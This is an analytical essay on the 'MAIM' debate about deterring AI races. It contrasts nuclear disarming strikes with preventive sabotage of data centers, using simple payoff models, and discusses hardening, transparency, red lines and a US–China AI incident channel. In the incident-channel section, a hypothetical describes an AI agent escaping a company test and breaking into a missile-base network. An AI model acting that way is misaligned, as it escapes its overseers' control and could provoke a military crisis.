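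Mistakes about the delay also matter more when progress is fast. With a four-month doubling time, an attacker that expects a one-year delay but gets eight months has overestimated the resulting gap by a factor of two. Estimates of the delay to Iran's program ranged from a few months to two years, even though inspectors had visited its facilities for decades.

The attacker also has to keep its own project running. A nuclear-armed rival with its missiles intact could retaliate by wrecking the attacker's data centers, and if each side then lost a year, the gap would be the same as before. An attacker that feared being overtaken would have taken the risk and gained nothing. One that mainly feared losing control of superintelligence might still welcome the extra year, but it could have sought that delay through an agreement instead.

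## What goes wrong when the two kinds of strike are confused

Writers on both sides of the MAIM debate switch between discussing disarming strikes and preventive ones, sometimes within a few sentences. This is often harmless. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, describes his definition of preventive attack as less a straitjacket than "something closer to pajamas", and a loose definition suits him because he wants to discourage attacks of every kind. The confusion becomes a problem when a writer applies a lesson about stability from one kind of strike to the other.

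### Silos, cities and data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their account of deterrence with the Cold War. They write that nations came to accept that any bold attempt to dominate everyone else "risked drawing a preemptive strike". They soon add that nuclear rivals concluded that attacking first could trigger their own destruction. Only the second claim describes mutual assured destruction. The first describes rivals attacking a state because it is growing too strong, which the superpowers didn't do. Each built tens of thousands of warheads, and neither attacked the other to stop it.

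Most Cold War examples of deterrence are of states that chose not to attack because they expected retaliation, but supporting MAIM requires examples of states that gave up building something because they expected an attack.

The terms also vary from text to text. The paper's abstract uses the term "preventive sabotage", but its authors' article in TIME uses "preemptive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja also call such sabotage preemption, and reserve "preventive war" for what a desperate Russia might do. They seem to sort attacks by severity instead of motive.

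Hendrycks and colleagues base their advice on data centers on two nuclear comparisons that don't fit together. They cite missile silos for placing data centers far from cities and the ABM Treaty for leaving them unfortified. But the superpowers hardened their silos so that the missiles inside could survive and retaliate, and the treaty left cities exposed while allowing each side to defend a field of silos. A data center built on this advice would be as remote as a silo but would lack the protection that silos had.

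Destroying an exposed city did not reduce retaliation, because the victim could still launch its missiles, but destroying an exposed data center delays the rival's project whether or not anyone retaliates. Attackers therefore have a reason to strike exposed data centers that they did not have for exposed cities, and the ABM Treaty is weak evidence that leaving data centers exposed will keep the peace. There may still be a good argument for leaving them exposed, but it has to rest on MAIM's own claim that governments won't start a project they expect to lose.

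The comparison with silos also obscures a risk of building in remote places. Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, since an attack would then look more likely to escalate. In the rule for denial strikes, K, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation and war, is therefore higher for a data center beside a city than for one in a desert. If a strike would gain the attacker 15, it isn't worth making when K is 16, but it becomes worth making if moving the data center to a desert lowers K to 10. Such a move suits MAIM, but a government that made it to protect its data centers would make an attack on them more likely.

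Some critics draw on the same history but give the opposite advice. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making data centers resilient, which in effect treats them as missiles, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as cities.

Mazarr hopes that resilience will help create an analogue to guaranteed retaliation, which he considers the true source of the nuclear peace. But a data center that survives an attack goes on training a model rather than retaliating. Hardening it is deterrence by denial, which aims to convince a rival that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr also wants to keep many ways of retaliating, and only that part of his proposal fits the nuclear comparison.

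### Whose retaliation?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM has them. Two of the seven concern retaliation, but the word means something different in each.

They ask whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, and answer that nobody knows what future AI attacks might look like or whether those attacks could break through defenses. That answer assumes a state has finished its AI and is attacking with it. They then ask whether a retaliatory strike would succeed, and answer that sabotage might fail because the project's owner could rebuild the data centers or move the training elsewhere. Here the retaliation is the sabotage, and the AI is unfinished. Later they warn that the United States might answer sabotage with nuclear weapons, which would make the project's owner the one retaliating.

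Protecting nuclear forces from attack and sabotaging a rival's AI project are separate problems, and the two models represent them with different variables. The weapons a state could still fire after an AI-designed attack on its nuclear forces determine C1, the attacker's cost of striking first. The saboteur's chance of stopping a project is s, and the project owner's nuclear reply is part of K. A state whose submarines could survive almost any attack would have a secure nuclear deterrent, but its threat of sabotage would still be empty if its hackers couldn't get into a single data center.

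The question of whether a state could survive a first strike hardly applies to sabotage, because a state that wrecks a half-trained model acts before anyone has hit it. It would apply if the leading state used the AI it already had to cripple its rivals' hackers and missiles in advance.

The dispute over attribution has the same flaw. Wildeford and Delaney say attribution would be difficult, but they are describing attacks made with AI, such as one by an autonomous swarm with no clear operator. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution is about attacks on AI, so both claims may be right. Wildeford and Delaney's objections about red lines and visibility are clearer because they are consistently about building AI.

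Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, combines the two ideas when she describes MAIM's proponents as warning that a rival's progress toward superintelligence could open a window for a "disarming preventive strike". A strike on the first few Soviet bombs would have been disarming, but bombing a data center wouldn't be, so the phrase makes the attack sound more decisive than it would be.

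Her essay also helps clear up the confusion, because she asks whether a government wants to deter a rival from developing an AI capability or from using it. She expects serious obstacles to deterring development. A government would have to describe a capability nobody has built yet and know when its rival was close to having it. Deterring a particular use is closer to ordinary deterrence, and secure retaliatory forces directly help with it.

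Lonergan also distinguishes deterrence from *compellence*, which means making a rival stop something it has already begun. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several companies are already pursuing superintelligence, so a threat meant to end those projects would be compellence. Strategists usually consider compellence harder than deterrence, because the target has to back down in public instead of quietly doing nothing.

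### One rivalry, two calculations

A hypothetical rivalry shows how much the two dangers can differ. Both states have survivable nuclear forces, so C1/C2 is 0.9 for each and the nuclear index is 0.81, as before.

One of the two governments is also considering a strike on the other's data centers, with the same odds as the original denial strike. With s at 0.6, r0 at 0.30, r1 at 0.15 and L at 100, the expected gain is 9. This is less than K, which is 10, so the government doesn't attack.

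Then the rival's research speeds up, raising its chance of a decisive advantage to 50 percent. A successful attack would cut that to 25 percent. The gain is now 0.6 × 0.25 × 100, or 15, so the attack is worthwhile. Nobody has moved a submarine or built a missile, so the nuclear index is still 0.81, and an analyst who watched only the index would miss the new incentive to attack.

If the rival hardens its data centers enough to reduce s from 0.6 to 0.3, the gain falls to 7.5 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Reducing s to any value below 0.4 would be enough. The index again doesn't change, because the hardening doesn't protect anything the rival would use to retaliate.

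The opposite can happen too. Suppose research stays at its original pace, but new sensors expose both sides' submarines and C1/C2 falls to 0.2 for each. The index drops to 0.04, and either side has a reason to strike if it sees a 20 percent chance of being attacked. Thicker concrete around the data centers would not reduce this incentive.

The two calculations are linked through K, which includes the risk of nuclear retaliation. An attacker that could destroy most of the rival's missiles would have less to fear after bombing a data center, and if K fell from 10 to 8, the attack would be worthwhile even at the original odds. Secure nuclear forces therefore give data centers some protection. Mueller thinks the American arsenal may do much to discourage large attacks on American infrastructure, but he is certain that some attacks would be too small, subtle or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response.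 Neither side can be sure in advance where that limit is.

### Trading delays

Suppose a follower is 12 months behind the leader and delays the leader by nine months, shrinking the gap to three. The leader still has its missiles and hackers, so it delays the follower by nine months in return, and the gap is 12 months again. Both have lost nine months of progress and paid for the damage.

The order of attack matters in a disarming strike because whoever goes first faces weaker retaliation. But here the leader can retaliate just as strongly as if the follower had waited. The gap would also end at 12 months if the leader attacked first.

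Both may attack anyway. If the leader holds back, the follower can cut the gap from 12 months to three by attacking. If the leader attacks, the follower can accept a gap of 21 months or attack as well and keep it at 12. Either way, attacking improves the follower's relative position by nine months, and the same is true for the leader. If each side judges that nine months outweigh the drawbacks of attacking, both attack and the gap stays at 12 months. Root's simplest model of the US–China race has a similar result. It is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

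Schelling's calculating players would hold back if each were sure enough that the other would too, so reassurance can end the kind of crisis he described. It would not stop the two rivals here, because attacking a rival that is certain to stay peaceful still gains nine months.

Mueller also remarks that a state losing the race might willingly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent. If the leader's reply delays the follower by only three months, because the follower has less to lose, the gap ends at six months instead of 12. He concludes that deterring such an attack would probably require a threat of more than equal damage to the attacker's AI industry. But a threat to escalate beyond that is harder to believe.

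A third competitor can leave the follower worse off even when the leader and the follower delay each other equally. A country that began 18 months behind the leader would end up nine months behind it and three months ahead of the follower.

### Two wrong conclusions

Strategists use the phrase "use it or lose it" for the pressure on a commander whose missiles may soon be destroyed. A missile that leaves in time can still hit its target. Exposed data centers don't create the same pressure, although Rehman and colleagues encourage that idea when they warn of a "hair-trigger" balance. The owner of a half-trained model has nothing to launch, and attacking the rival immediately would save the data center only if the attack destroyed whatever threatened it. The owner is more likely to copy the weights elsewhere, hide the project or hurry to finish it. Those responses can make a rivalry more dangerous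 over several months, but they don't require a decision within hours.

The attacker usually has time as well. Suppose a rival project has a 30 percent chance of success, spread evenly over a year. Its chance of succeeding in any one week is about 0.6 percent, so with L at 100, a government that waits a week to check its intelligence adds at most about 0.6 to its expected loss. In a nuclear crisis, a government that sees a 30 percent chance of attack tonight, with C2 at 100, risks an expected loss of 30 by waiting. The two situations become more alike if AI progress is very fast. If the project's whole 30 percent chance falls within three weeks, waiting one week adds as much as 10 to the expected loss.

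Governments that make this mistake could create a crisis. A government that feared for its data centers might put its nuclear forces on alert, which would give its rival a real reason to fear a nuclear attack. The first government might also automate its retaliation. Mueller mentions this as the ultimate way to make a threat of retaliation credible, and compares it to the strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine. A country that did this to protect its computers would risk accidental war even though neither side had much reason to strike first.

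The opposite mistake is to assume that peace will last because nuclear forces are secure. In the example, attacking compute became worthwhile even though those forces had not changed.

Fearon's argument is easy to misread this way. He says that secure nuclear forces would limit what the leader in AI could do to its rivals. That is a claim about L, the loss from falling behind, as well as about the safety of the missiles. With the faster research in the example, the attack is no longer worthwhile once L falls below about 67. Nuclear weapons would therefore prevent the attack in the way Fearon describes only if leaders believed the weapons had removed at least a third of the loss they feared.

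Losing the AI race would do a country some harm in any case. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the targeting of conventional weapons and help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A government could agree with him that its country was safe from conquest and still think the race important enough to justify a covert attack.

### What the same measure does in each case

Governments could take the same measures against both dangers, with different results. The last column shows how each measure would affect the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on.

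| Measure | Against a disarming strike | Against a preventive strike on compute | Effect on MAIM's threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardening** | Protected silos and command posts preserve retaliation, so both sides can afford to wait | Protected data centers are harder to disable, but rivals may attack before the work is finished | Weakens it |
| **Dispersal** | An attacker has to find and destroy more forces at once | Each successful attack causes less delay | Weakens it, and may hide projects that rivals want to watch |
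| **Transparency** | Can show that no attack is coming, but may reveal where weapons are | Can show that a project is harmless, but may confirm that it is dangerous or help a saboteur | Strengthens it by showing rivals what to threaten |
| **Red lines** | Both sides can recognize a nuclear attack | Developers learn what would provoke an attack, but may work right up to the limit | Strengthens it if rivals enforce the limit, and weakens it if they let a violation pass |
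| **Crisis channels** | Can correct a false alarm | Do little about the fear of being overtaken | Can make limited sabotage less risky and so more believable |

**Hardening** provokes an attack only under certain conditions. At the original odds, the gain from attacking this year is 9. If K is 8 and the government expects the gain to rise to 15 next year, it would rather wait and see whether an attack is still necessary. But if it learns that the rival will finish a bunker by then, next year's gain drops to 7.5, which is less than K. The government must then attack this year or not at all, and it attacks because this year's gain exceeds K. If K were 10, the same bunker would prevent an attack next year without prompting one this year. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that hardening can be dangerous, but mainly when an attack is already worthwhile.

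A bunker also does little against cheap attacks, so a developer that spent its money on one would leave its rivals the cheapest way to attack. Mueller points out that an attack that costs almost nothing can be worth trying even if its chance of success is tiny. If a covert cyberattack had a K of 2 and removed as much danger as bombing, the developer's defenses would have to reduce the attack's chance of success below 8 percent, at the later odds, to make it not worth trying.

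Mueller considers most resilience measures unthreatening, because spare capacity and protected buildings don't help a state attack anyone. MAIM's proponents would reply that these measures help the state win the race. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. Those companies may unintentionally weaken MAIM's threat by building for their own convenience.

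**Transparency** has to reveal different things in each case. A state that fears a disarming strike wants to know whether its rival's forces are preparing to attack. A state that fears being overtaken wants to know what its rival's chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. Miles Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outside a data center whether its work was authorized. He suggests that inspectors might account for enough of a country's computing power to make the remainder, which he calls "dark compute", acceptably small.

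Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies enforce standards that separate military from civilian AI, such as distinct hardware. Such standards could help a government judge how much of a rival's military power depends on AI. They would do less to reassure a government that fears superintelligence, because a private company could build it in a civilian data center.

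Sarah Kreps wants the AI race to move faster. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when states can't tell how far their rivals have come, and that a quicker, more open race could give them a shared understanding of the risks. Openness can reduce false alarms by clearing up misunderstandings. But in Powell's model, a faster shift in power is harder to bargain over and can cause a war even when both sides see it coming and agree about its size.

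Red lines are simplest when they forbid an attack. MIRI notes that a line against AI development has to be drawn where rivals can detect the work and still interrupt it. Mueller adds that with an explicit line, an opponent knows how close it can safely come, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it farther away.

Brundage distinguishes a preemptive strike from a threat to enforce agreed safety and security standards. In his account, states are tempted to strike partly because no such standards exist. Agreed standards would make an attack easier to foresee and perhaps to justify, but the attack would still be preventive if it destroyed a capability the violator didn't yet have.

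### The US–China incident channel

On September 25, 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

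An incident channel is well suited to a false alarm, and it is most valuable when nuclear forces are least secure. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a network at a Chinese missile base, Beijing might raise its estimate of the chance of an American attack from 5 percent to 25 percent. If it thought its missiles were exposed and its threshold for striking were 20 percent, it would then have a reason to strike. A prompt and convincing explanation from Washington might lower the estimate to 10 percent. If China's missiles could survive an attack and its threshold were 90 percent, the false alarm would give it no reason to strike, even without an explanation.

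Reassurance would do much less for a government that feared being overtaken than for one that feared attack. Even if Washington truthfully said that it had no plans to attack, China would expect to gain just as much as before from delaying an American project.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries with the same information. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risk. If both think being first is worth the added risk, they are likely to speed up, and a hotline would have no misunderstanding to correct. Abraham, Kavner and Moon expect the incentives to keep favoring speed until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks. The dialogue could contribute to that if it convinced both governments that neither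 could be sure of controlling a superintelligence.

The channel could also make sabotage more attractive. Suppose China disrupts an American training run and then uses the channel to say the operation is limited and already over. If China expects this message to restrain the American response, K might fall from 10 to 8, and an attack with a gain of 9 becomes worthwhile. MAIM's proponents might welcome that because it makes the threat of limited sabotage more believable, but a government that wanted to prevent all attacks would see it as a drawback.

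To reduce the preventive motive, the two governments would have to exchange information about the projects themselves, such as notice of their largest training runs, and be able to verify it. China would have less reason to attack if the American projects turned out to be less advanced than it feared, but more reason to attack if it learned from the notices that an intelligence recursion was under way.
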